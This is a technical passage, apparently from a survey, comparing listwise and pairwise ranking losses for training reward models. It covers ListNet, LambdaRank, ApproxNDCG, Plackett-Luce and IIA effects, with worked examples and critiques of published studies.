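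The negative gradient of the loss with respect to each score is $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ is the response's probability under the labels and $q_i$ is its probability under the scores. Training therefore raises a response's score when $q_i$ is below $p_i$ and lowers it when $q_i$ is above. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match, which happens when every difference between scores equals the difference between the corresponding labels. Unlike ListMLE, ListNet thus has a finite target even when the model already ranks the responses correctly, so long training does not inflate the scores indefinitely.

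The labels also affect the direction of the pushes. The four summaries have the same order in every row of the table below.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | How labels become probabilities | Target probabilities | Pushes on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | Softmax | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | +0.12, +0.04, −0.15, −0.01 |
| 3, 2.9, 0.1, 0 | Softmax | 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.03, +0.26, −0.21, −0.02 |
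| 3, 2, 1, 0 | Divide by the sum | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | −0.03, +0.14, −0.07, −0.04 |

With labels of 3 and 2.9, A and B are almost equally good, and training lowers the score of A, the best summary, because its lead over B is too large. Dividing the labels by their sum, as Liu and colleagues do, also lowers A's score. It gives D, whose label is zero, a target probability of zero, which D could reach only with an infinitely low score. When one response has the label 1 and the rest have 0, this version of the loss is the same as the best-of-set loss.

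Xia and colleagues objected that ListNet can penalise a correct ranking for being too confident, sometimes more heavily than an incorrect one. They also showed that ListNet's results depend on how ranked positions are turned into labels. They tested five ways of doing this on artificial lists of 15 points, and ListNet's exact-order accuracy, the share of lists it put entirely in the right order, ranged from 0.77 to 0.92.

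The strength of this objection depends on where the labels come from. If they measure quality, a limit on the lead is useful information. If a developer only has a ranking and labels it 3, 2, 1 and 0, the equal gaps are made up, and ListNet will train the reward model to reproduce them. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) built graded data by combining human-written explanations with four worse tiers made from templates. In one of its examples, a reward model trained with ListNet scored the five tiers 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13. Evenly spaced labels would produce such even steps, and the order of the four lower tiers was fixed by design.

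### Scores still have no absolute level

It is tempting to think that a loss on a whole ranking gives the scores an absolute scale, which pairwise comparisons cannot do. Descriptions of Plackett-Luce encourage this by assigning each response a positive "worth". But only ratios of worths enter the formula. Adding 10 to every score in the group multiplies each numerator and each denominator by $e^{10}$, and the factor cancels at every stage:

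$$\frac{e^{r_k+c}}{\sum_{j\ge k} e^{r_j+c}} = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k} e^{r_j}}.$$

The loss would still be 1.70 if the four summaries scored 12.0, 11.0, 11.2 and 9.5, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. For the same reason, the gradients with respect to the scores always sum to zero. This is also true of ListNet and any other loss that depends only on score differences or on the sorted order. Ranking more responses to a prompt therefore gives more information about their relative scores but none about their common level.

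Rankings determine the underlying reward only up to an added constant, as Sargood and colleagues note in work that fits a Plackett-Luce loss to ranked groups to combine several reward models into one. Theoretical work has to address this explicitly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, who study reward models that are linear in fixed features, require the weights to sum to zero so that the true reward is identifiable.

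Doubling all four scores lowers the Plackett-Luce loss from 1.70 to 1.26, even though B and C remain in the wrong order, because the model assigns higher probability to the choices it has right. When annotators disagree or make mistakes, the amount of noise determines how far apart the fitted scores should be. If the rankings are perfectly consistent and the model can reproduce them, the scores can grow without limit, as under Bradley-Terry.

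Ranking the responses to a prompt does not fix the overall level of their scores, so developers need another way to set it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes one option, pointwise training, which uses a numerical rating as the target for each response's score. Another option is to penalize squared scores, as CheemsRM did.

A listwise loss also leaves the reward model's input unchanged. The model normally reads the prompt with one response at a time, and the loss then combines the scores. B's score is therefore 1.0 whether or not C is in the group, and the finished model can score a single response. A model that reads the whole group at once can compare B and C directly, but its score for B may depend on the other responses in the group. Xiaofeng Zhu takes a step toward this with a recurrent network that refines each document's score based on the documents already selected.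 Developers can combine either kind of model with any of these losses.

### Losses aimed at a ranking metric

Search engineers usually judge a ranking by a metric that gives extra weight to the top of the list. The most common is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives each item a gain that grows with its label, and divides that gain by a discount that grows with its position:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\ell_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{pos}_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\text{highest possible DCG}}.$$

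Here $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the item's position after sorting by score. A perfect order has an NDCG of 1. Suppose summaries A, B, C and D have labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. The reference order has a DCG of 9.39, and the reward model's order, A, C, B, D, has a DCG of 9.13. Swapping B and C therefore lowers the NDCG by less than 3%, to 0.97.

Gradient descent cannot optimize NDCG directly. If C's score falls from 1.2 to 1.01, the order and NDCG stay the same. When it drops below 1.0, NDCG jumps to 1. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), traced the problem to such metrics depending on scores only through the sorted order. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where two scores are equal.

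Their solution, LambdaRank, skips the step of writing down a loss and specifies the pushes themselves. For each pair in which $i$ has a higher label than $j$, it takes the force from the pairwise loss and multiplies it by the amount NDCG would change if the two items swapped positions:

$$\lambda_{ij} = \sigma(r_j-r_i)\,\lvert\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\rvert.$$

Training pushes $i$ up and $j$ down by this amount. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) illustrates the purpose with a search result list that has 13 misordered pairs. Moving the relevant document at the top down three places and another relevant document up five reduces the count to 11. The plain pairwise loss rewards this change, even though the new list is worse for someone reading from the top.

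On the four summaries, the weights shift the effort towards pairs that include A.

| Pair | Pairwise force | Change in NDCG if swapped | LambdaRank force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.27 | 0.213 | 0.057 |
| A, C | 0.31 | 0.236 | 0.073 |
| A, D | 0.08 | 0.424 | 0.032 |
| B, C | 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| B, D | 0.18 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| C, D | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

The only misordered pair, B and C, receives 8% of the total force, compared with 36% under the plain pairwise loss. B's net push is slightly negative, at −0.04, because its comparison with A outweighs the others. The error still shrinks because C is pushed down more, at −0.09. This weighting makes sense when developers use the reward model to pick a single best response. It suits group-based policy training less well because GRPO and RLOO turn every score in the group into an advantage, so the error between B and C also affects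 the policy.

LambdaRank needs graded labels for the gains, and it sorts the group and visits every pair at each step. For any fixed order, the pushes are the gradient of a weighted pairwise loss, but the pair weights change whenever the order does, so no simple formula describes what training minimises overall. Burges reports that his team tested trained models empirically by moving their parameters slightly in random directions and looking for improvements in NDCG. If 459 random directions all make NDCG worse, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. Such a result is evidence that the model is at a local optimum on the training data, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

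### Smooth approximations

Another approach replaces the metric with a smooth function that is close to it. Qin, Liu and Li (2009), in *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures*, start from the observation that an item's position is one plus the number of items with higher scores. Their method, ApproxNDCG, replaces each yes-or-no comparison in that count with a logistic function:

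$$\widehat{\mathrm{pos}}_i = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(\alpha(r_j-r_i)\big).$$

Putting these estimated positions into the NDCG formula gives a differentiable approximation of NDCG, which training maximises. An item's score rises or falls according to how much a small change in its position, and in the positions of nearby items, would improve this approximate NDCG.

The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharp the comparison is. With $\alpha=10$, the estimated positions of C and B are 2.12 and 2.88, close to the true 2 and 3. With $\alpha=1$ they are 2.29 and 2.46, which are hard to tell apart. With $\alpha=100$ they are almost exactly right, but the function is then nearly as flat as NDCG, and the gradient that should correct the mistake almost disappears. The best setting also depends on the typical size of the score differences, which changes during training.

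Each item's estimated position depends on every other item, so Qin and colleagues give the computation as proportional to $K^2$. Bailleux and colleagues list it as $K\log K$, which would cover the sorting but not the sums that estimate the positions. An earlier method, SoftRank, adds Gaussian noise to the scores and optimises the expected NDCG, which takes computation proportional to $K^3$.

ApproxNDCG's many local optima are a bigger practical concern. Qin and colleagues restarted training several times from random weights and kept the best result, which was feasible for small ranking models. Repeating the training of a large reward model would take a lot of compute. Their other suggestion, to train with a more robust ranking loss first and then continue with ApproxNDCG, is easier to apply to reward models.

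### Using the same losses on a policy

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers also applied these losses directly to policies, without a separate reward model in the final step. The policy's implicit reward takes the place of the score:

$$s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Shift invariance makes this substitution possible. The true reward that corresponds to a policy contains another term that takes too much computation to evaluate. That term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response in the group and drops out of the Plackett-Luce formula just as it drops out of Bradley-Terry.

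*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) included a Plackett-Luce version of its loss but reported no experiments with it. Later work on a method called PRO studied that approach in more detail. In 2024, Liu and colleagues showed that both losses amount to ListMLE with the policy's implicit rewards as scores, and put them in a common framework with pairwise and metric-based losses. *COS-DPO* (2024) makes a similar connection for ListNet, whose loss reduces to the pairwise DPO loss when there are two responses labeled 1 and 0.

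LiPO's own method, LiPO-λ, uses LambdaRank-style weights and therefore needs graded labels. To get them, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and had an 11-billion-parameter model compare every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. The weights depend on how the policy's current scores rank the responses, so they change as the policy learns, whereas ListMLE uses a fixed reference order.

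Later methods use smooth versions of NDCG. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) replaces the sort in NDCG with a differentiable one, in which a response can belong partly to several positions. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also train a policy on a differentiable approximation of NDCG. In all of these methods, the loss changes the probability of each response, so the ranking of the training responses can improve because the bad ones become less likely, even if the good ones don't become more likely.

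## Pairwise and listwise losses compared

A developer with ranked responses can fit the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings, or split the rankings into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. Fitting whole rankings is slightly more precise in theory, but neither method is consistently better in experiments that compare them on similar rankings. The form of the data matters more. When annotators name only the best of several responses, a listwise fit can give higher scores to the kind of response that most people like less.

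### Precision and the number of responses

Zhu and colleagues compared pairwise and listwise fits mathematically. They assume that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is like training only the last layer of a language model. With either fit, the error in the estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rankings. Splitting rankings into pairs works because each pair within a Plackett-Luce ranking, taken alone, follows Bradley-Terry. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the same property to extend its guarantees from pairs to rankings.

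Zhu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, fitting the full likelihood estimates the true weights with less variance than splitting rankings into pairs. Splitting treats pairs that share a response as independent evidence, so it weights them less well.

When the responses are about equally good, a short calculation gives the size of the advantage. Count the information from one comparison of two fresh responses as 1. A group of $K$ fresh responses then provides

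$$I_{\text{full}} = 2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big), \qquad I_{\text{split}} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}, \qquad I_{\text{best}} = 2\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum is one stage of the Plackett-Luce model, with $m$ responses still available. Choosing only the best response from a set involves just the first stage.

| Responses in the group | Pairs in the ranking | Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | Full ranking, split into pairs | Best response only |
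|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses about 6% of the information for a ranking of four responses and an eighth for a ranking of nine. These figures would change if some responses were clearly better than others. Still, a developer who ranks four responses per prompt could make up the loss by collecting 6% more rankings. Asking only for the best response loses much more, since even a choice from a very large set gives less information than two comparisons.

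*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared learning from rankings with learning from single choices in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, using 25 queries. Rankings led to the true reward function faster, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing one of five.

Published guarantees took longer to reflect the value of larger groups. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists three earlier results whose error bounds grow with the square or the cube of $K$. Because an error bound is only an upper limit, these proofs failed to show a benefit from longer rankings but did not show that longer rankings make learning worse.

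Lee and colleagues prove one for a learner that chooses which responses to show the annotator. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, assembles each set to maximise the learner's average uncertainty about it. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses, the gap between the best response's reward and that of the response the learner would pick is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Going from two responses to eight halves this ceiling. The same paper proves that no method can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which leaves a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ unresolved.

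Lee and colleagues, who make the strongest theoretical case for longer rankings, also ran their algorithm with both losses, and the version that split rankings into pairs performed better. The pairwise version also needed less computation because it can evaluate every pair directly, while choosing an informative set under Plackett-Luce requires averaging over the rankings that the annotator might return.

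Neither fit guarantees a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however much data the reward model has. Responses that rarely appear in the data can get inflated scores by chance, and the policy then picks those. They propose lowering the scores of poorly covered responses and prove that this works for pairwise data and for split rankings.

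### Sensitivity to near-certain preferences

A reward model also has to predict preferences missing from its training data. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how much such a prediction changes when the model's other predictions change slightly. Under Bradley-Terry, two preferences determine a third, because the score difference between $i$ and $j$ is the difference between $i$ and $k$ plus the difference between $k$ and $j$.

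Suppose annotators prefer $i$ to $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ to $j$ 2% of the time, and never compare $i$ with $j$. One trained model predicts 99.99% for the first preference and another predicts 98.01%, while both get the second exactly right. The first model then predicts that $i$ beats $j$ 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the first model, but its own formula yields 99.5%.) The predictions for $i$ and $j$ differ this much because a preference of 99.99% corresponds to a score lead of 9.2 and one of 98.01% to a lead of 3.9, and this difference of more than 5 points carries over from $i$ and $k$ to $i$ and $j$.

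Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They held one preference at 99% and varied another. Small changes in the training mix moved some of the model's preferences from near 0 to near 1, though not always where the theory predicted.

They also prove that Plackett-Luce with more than two options is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry, and conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust. However, for Bradley-Terry the theorem measures how fast the probability of one pair changes with that of another pair, while for Plackett-Luce it measures how fast the probability of a whole ranking changes with that of another whole ranking. A ranking's probability is a product of several numbers below one, which makes its rate of change smaller.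 If both models have the same scores, they give the same probability for $i$ against $j$, and that probability is equally sensitive in both.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect steadier scores from a listwise loss. Ranking $i$, $j$ and $k$ together does help, because the annotator then compares $i$ with $j$ directly and the model no longer has to infer which is better. That benefit comes from the data, so a pairwise loss on all three pairs has it too.

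### Score compression and the explanation study

The most striking figures in favour of a listwise loss come from Bailleux and colleagues, who trained reward models to judge explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the five tiers in the groups described earlier were made from templates, and the lowest of these four is nonsense about penguins and umbrellas.

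Bailleux and colleagues argue that some losses cause score compression, in which a reward model scores responses of very different quality within a narrow range. In one example, a model trained by regression gave the best explanation 0.51 and the nonsense 0.48. Such small differences leave the policy with little to learn from. They measure compression with the separation ratio, the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the quality labels. The table shows their main comparison, on the 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa-base. It also shows how many steps a policy took to converge when trained with PPO on each reward model's scores.

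| Loss | NDCG | Separation ratio | Policy training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the labels | 0.789 | 0.089 | Did not converge |
| Binary Bradley-Terry | 0.815 | 0.124 | 3,200 |
| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.341 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.523 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.996 | 0.920 | 1,000 |

The policies also differed in quality. The one trained with ListNet's scores reached 4.1 out of 5, with errors in 9% of its explanations. The binary Bradley-Terry policy reached 3.2, with errors in 18%, and the regression policy reached 2.9, with errors in 34%.

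These results do not show that a listwise loss makes better use of a ranking. ListNet was trained on numerical quality labels and fits the gaps between them, which pushes its separation ratio toward 1. RankNet and Bradley-Terry use only the order of the explanations, so their losses do not tie the spread of the scores to the labels. Multiplying RankNet's scores by 2.7 would give it the same separation ratio as ListNet without changing any rankings. It would also change policy training, because PPO weighs the reward against a fixed KL penalty. The study did not rerun policy training with all the reward models on the same scale, which would show how much of ListNet's speed came from better ordering.

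Graded labels cannot be the whole explanation, since regression also used them and had the lowest ratio. Its low ratio seems to reflect a poor fit more than an inherent flaw of regression. When a least-squares fit is optimally scaled, its separation ratio equals its correlation with the labels. The regression model's rank correlation was 0.51, so a ratio near 0.5 would be normal. Increasing the spread of its scores would probably have lowered its training loss.

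Bradley-Terry and RankNet have the same loss formula, so the gap between them also needs explaining. The study lists RankNet's computation as growing with the square of the group size and binary Bradley-Terry's as growing in proportion to it, which suggests that the binary version used fewer pairs. If so, the rise from 0.124 to 0.341 came from using more of the ranking, while still using a pairwise loss.

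The explanations were made from templates, which limits the conclusions further. A model can learn to recognise a handful of fixed phrasings without learning to judge explanations. All four larger models in the study (2.7 to 7 billion parameters) ordered the groups perfectly, but real responses from one language model are much harder to tell apart.

Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile:

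- The results for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG are the same to three decimals on RoBERTa-base and on a larger model, DeBERTa-v3. Separate training runs would hardly produce that.
- ListNet's separation ratio on RoBERTa-base is 0.920 in the main comparison and 0.765 in a comparison of models. On DeBERTa-v3 it is 0.847.
- The settings give policy training 3,000 steps, but the run with Bradley-Terry took 3,200 to converge.
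- RankNet's training loss fell to 0.11 on DeBERTa-v3, while its scores on validation data spanned only 0.43. With scores that close together, the average pairwise loss cannot fall below 0.50.

ListNet has the highest ratio in every version, so it may really be ahead, even if the margin is uncertain. According to the abstract, pairwise losses are more robust to noisy natural annotations, but ListNet beat RankNet on all four datasets in the detailed results. None of the five losses was the Plackett-Luce likelihood, so the study offers little guidance to a developer who has rankings but no grades.

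### Training both ways on robot rankings

Two studies of simulated robots come closer to a fair test, because neither loss uses grades. Their reward models score clips or images of a robot's behaviour instead of text.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung et al., 2024) introduced LiRE, which builds long rankings of clips from ordinary pairwise comparisons. It starts with one clip and inserts each new one by binary search. The annotator compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list, answers "better", "worse" or "equal", and repeats this in the remaining half until the clip has a place. Each clip takes several comparisons to place, so 500 comparisons cover about 240 clips, while independent pairs would cover 1,000. In return, each comparison yields about 11 training pairs.

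LiRE trains on all those pairs with a pairwise loss. Choi and colleagues also tried a Plackett-Luce loss on their ranked lists and report that the pairwise loss did better in most cases. This may be partly because Plackett-Luce does not allow for ties. A typical list had about 47 clips on nine levels, or roughly five tied clips per level.

The gains from ranking were large in some tasks. The table shows how often policies closed a box, with 500 comparisons in each case.

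| Score function | Independent pairs | Pairs from ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (standard Bradley-Terry) | 10% | 23% |
| Linear | 11% | 52% |

The linear version replaces $e^{r_i}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$ with $r_i/(r_i+r_j)$, where rewards must be positive. Choi and colleagues explain that this has the same effect as training the standard model and then using the exponential of its score as the reward. The exponential widens the gaps between the best clips. This gives some support to the idea behind score compression, that the policy depends on the spacing of scores as well as their order. It also shows that developers can change the spacing without a listwise loss.

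Choi and colleagues then flipped up to 30% of the preference labels at random. Success rates fell less with ranked lists than with independent pairs. In a lever-pulling task, the policy trained on ranked lists with 30% noise did better than the one trained on independent pairs with no noise. Both used a pairwise loss with the linear score function, so the loss cannot explain the difference. A wrong answer during the binary search can misplace a clip, but most of the many pairs that include the clip may still be correct. Random flips do not imitate people's mistakes, which tend to cluster in close comparisons, but the team also reports good results with real human feedback.

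In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three, four or five images by how far the robot had progressed in its task. They trained one set of reward models on these rankings with Plackett-Luce and another with Bradley-Terry on all the implied pairs, using the same number of ranking requests for both. They also tested two methods that ask about only two images at a time.

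In a drawer-opening task, the best Plackett-Luce setup reached a mean success rate of 86%, matching a policy trained on the true reward. Katkuri and colleagues stress that in each of the three tasks, at least one ranking size performed as well as the other methods or better. That is a lenient standard, because Plackett-Luce gets three attempts per task and the two-image methods get one. A ranking-based method had the highest mean success rate in two tasks, and a two-image method had it in the third. Neither of the two ranking-based methods consistently outperformed the other.

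Lee and colleagues and Choi and colleagues found an advantage for pairwise losses, while Katkuri and colleagues had mixed results. With three to five responses, the theorem about variance predicts an advantage of less than a tenth for the full likelihood, which the treatment of ties or an inaccurate model of preferences can easily outweigh. All three teams worked outside ordinary text reward modeling, so a direct comparison on a large language model could turn out differently.

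### Similar responses and irrelevant alternatives

Plackett-Luce assumes what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The relative chance of choosing one option over another must not depend on what else is on offer:

$$\frac{P(i \text{ is best})}{P(j \text{ is best})} = e^{r_i-r_j} \quad \text{in every group that contains } i \text{ and } j.$$

Near-copies of a response break this assumption because they split its votes. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat".

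A group of two cannot include such a third option. To test larger groups, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 as a simulated annotator, asking it to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. The annotator chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether it compared two answers or four.

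Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. They trained another on 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, and the annotator picked the best of the four. They tested both reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs agreed with the annotator about 70% of the time, close to the highest rate possible with an annotator whose preferences were this divided. The model trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

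The reversal happens because the loss fits the popularity of individual answers. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the votes, so each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The GPT-4 answers would have needed more than 75% of the votes between them to rank above the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that others gave similar results.

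Xu and colleagues also prove a general version for groups that a policy samples at random. Suppose the policy writes the majority's preferred type with probability $\zeta$. With enough data, the fit favours the wrong type whenever the majority's share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{K}}{1-\zeta^{K}-(1-\zeta)^{K}}.$$

This threshold is the average share of places that the preferred type fills in groups containing both types. For pairs it is always 50%, which is the right threshold. For groups of four it is 66% if the policy writes the preferred type 80% of the time, and 73% if it does so 95% of the time. The threshold rises as the policy gets better at writing what most people want. This rise is a particular risk for developers who retrain a reward model on choices among the policy's latest samples.

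### A case with 100 annotators

Full rankings of the same responses do not produce this reversal. Suppose 100 annotators each see three responses of one type and one of another. Sixty prefer the first type and have no preference among its three responses. The other 40 prefer the single response. A response with reward $r$ has weight $e^{r}$. Let each majority response have weight 1 and the minority response have weight $w$. A good reward model should have $w$ below 1.

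If the annotators name only the best response, each majority response gets 20 votes and the minority response gets 40. The fit gives $w=2$.

If they rank all four, 60 of them put the minority response last and 40 put it first. Any majority response therefore beats the minority response 60 to 40. Splitting the rankings into all their pairs gives $w=40/60=0.67$, the same value that direct comparisons between the two types would give.

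The Plackett-Luce fit to the full rankings takes one more step. At the best fit, the share of annotators who pick the minority response before the last place, 40%, must equal the share that the model predicts over the three stages:

$$0.4=\frac{w}{3+w}+0.6\,\frac{w}{2+w}+0.6\,\frac{w}{1+w}.$$

The factor of 0.6 appears because only 60 annotators still have the minority response available at the later stages. The solution is $w\approx 0.41$. The first stage alone would give $w=2$, as before, but 60 annotators pass over the minority response again at each of the next two stages, which lowers its weight.

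Partial rankings fall in between.

| What annotators report | Minority weight, Plackett-Luce | Minority weight, all recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Top two in order | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Full ranking | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Only pairs from full rankings recover the true division of opinion. The full Plackett-Luce fit identifies the majority preference but overstates the majority, since a weight of 0.41 implies that 29% of people would prefer the minority response in a direct comparison, when 40% do. This is one case where splitting rankings into pairs can be more accurate than using the supposedly more efficient full likelihood. These annotators do not follow the Plackett-Luce model that Zhu and colleagues' result assumes.

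Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a best-of-set choice into several pairwise ones could be more robust, but warn that it may have other flaws. In the first row of the table, this conversion changes nothing. Each of the 40 votes for the minority response becomes three wins over majority responses, 120 in total. Each of the 60 votes for a majority response becomes one win over the minority response. The ratio is still 2 to 1, because the annotators who cast those 60 votes never reported that they also preferred the other two majority responses to the minority one.

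Pairwise data does not protect every training method from near-duplicates either. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues also analyse, trains the policy directly, using the policy's log-probability of a response as the score. A policy must divide its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea. If 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent phrasings and 40% prefer one with 100, a policy that fits these preferences exactly gives the more popular idea only 13% of its output. Direct Preference Optimization avoids this problem on pairs by measuring probabilities relative to the starting model, but on best-of-set choices it fails in the same way as a separate reward model.

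Listwise data fail for a reward model when they record only the best response in each group and most of the responses in the group are of one kind. Ranking the top two responses weakens the distortion, and in this example a full ranking removed the reversal under both losses. Developers who can collect only single choices, for example from support staff who pick one of several suggested replies, can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates or by including the same number of responses of each kind. With two responses of each kind, the majority in this example would need only half the votes to come out ahead.

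## Which ranked groups teach the reward model most

Near-duplicates are part of the broader problem of choosing which responses annotators rank together. A reward model learns different things from four similar answers than from four that range from excellent to useless, though both groups take about the same time to read. Researchers disagree on whether large or small quality gaps are more useful, partly because they measure different gaps.

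### How much one comparison reveals

Statisticians measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which is higher when the label's probability depends more sharply on the weights they want to estimate. More information means a smaller error in the fitted weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this idea to a reward model's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w^\top\phi$. Under Bradley-Terry, one comparison of responses $i$ and $j$ provides

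$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top, \qquad p = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when the scores are equal, about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The rest is the squared difference in features, written as a matrix because there are many features.

A comparison is most informative when the two responses have similar scores but different content. For example, one summary might be accurate but dull, and another lively with a small mistake. The annotator's choice then shows how to weigh accuracy against style. Near-copies also have similar scores, but their features barely differ, so comparing them teaches the model almost nothing. Very unequal pairs also teach it little, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

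Responses with equal scores are not always the most informative, though. If two responses differ in only one feature, a small score gap means a small feature difference, and the information is proportional to the squared gap times $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the scores are equal.

| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Squared gap × $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
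| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |

In this case the best gap is about 2.4. With many features, large differences can cancel out in the score, and closer pairs become more useful. Shen and colleagues recommend moderate reward differences and varied content.

### Why close pairs get unreliable labels

A label on a close pair gives a lot of information about the size of the reward gap but little about which response is better. Under Bradley-Terry, it takes about 10 labels to distinguish a gap of 2 from zero by two standard errors, and about 400 for a gap of 0.2. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, find the same pattern for full rankings under a broad family of noise distributions. When the noise is large compared with the gaps, halving the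 smallest gap the ranking has to get right roughly quadruples the number of rankings needed.

A reward model learns from similar comparisons across many prompts, so it doesn't need 400 labels on each pair. Still, each label on a close pair is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such labels can be both noisy and expensive.

The factor $p(1-p)$ already allows for this randomness, but not for mistakes that Bradley-Terry leaves out, such as a judge misreading a response. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) represents these mistakes as a random error added to the true gap. If errors of +2 and −2 are equally likely, the apparent gap shrinks by a larger share for closer pairs. A true gap of 4 then produces the same average preference as an error-free gap of 2.7, a gap of 2 the same as 1.05, and a gap of 0.2 the same as 0.08.

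Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage and recommend training on pairs with large gaps. Shrinkage alone is a weak reason to do so with a reward model, because dividing all scores by the same number leaves every ranking unchanged. The better reason is that an error seldom reverses the label of a pair with a large gap.

Inattention also makes labels on close pairs less useful. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the annotator's choice as depending on the true gap multiplied by an attention factor. Halving that factor cuts the maximum information per label to a quarter, so estimating a gap near zero with the same precision takes about four times as many labels.

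### Quality, prediction and agreement

Discussions of "close" or "hard" pairs often mix up three quantities. The true quality gap is the difference an ideal judge would find between two responses. Nobody can observe it, so researchers use ratings from an AI judge or a stronger reward model. The predicted gap is the difference between the current model's scores, and it changes during training. Annotator agreement is how often people choose the same response.

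Low agreement can mean that two responses are equally good, but it can also mean that annotators were careless or wanted different things, as in the Oppenheimer example. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that a single comparison cannot reveal both the quality gap and the annotator's attention. Repeating the comparison doesn't help, because a 55% preference could come from a small gap judged carefully or a large gap judged carelessly.

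The predicted gap determines how strongly a pair affects training. For each pair of the four news summaries, the table shows the Bradley-Terry force and what it would be if the annotator had mistakenly reversed the pair.

| Pair | Predicted gap | $p(1-p)$ | Force, correct label | Force, reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
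| B, C | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B, D | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| C, D | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

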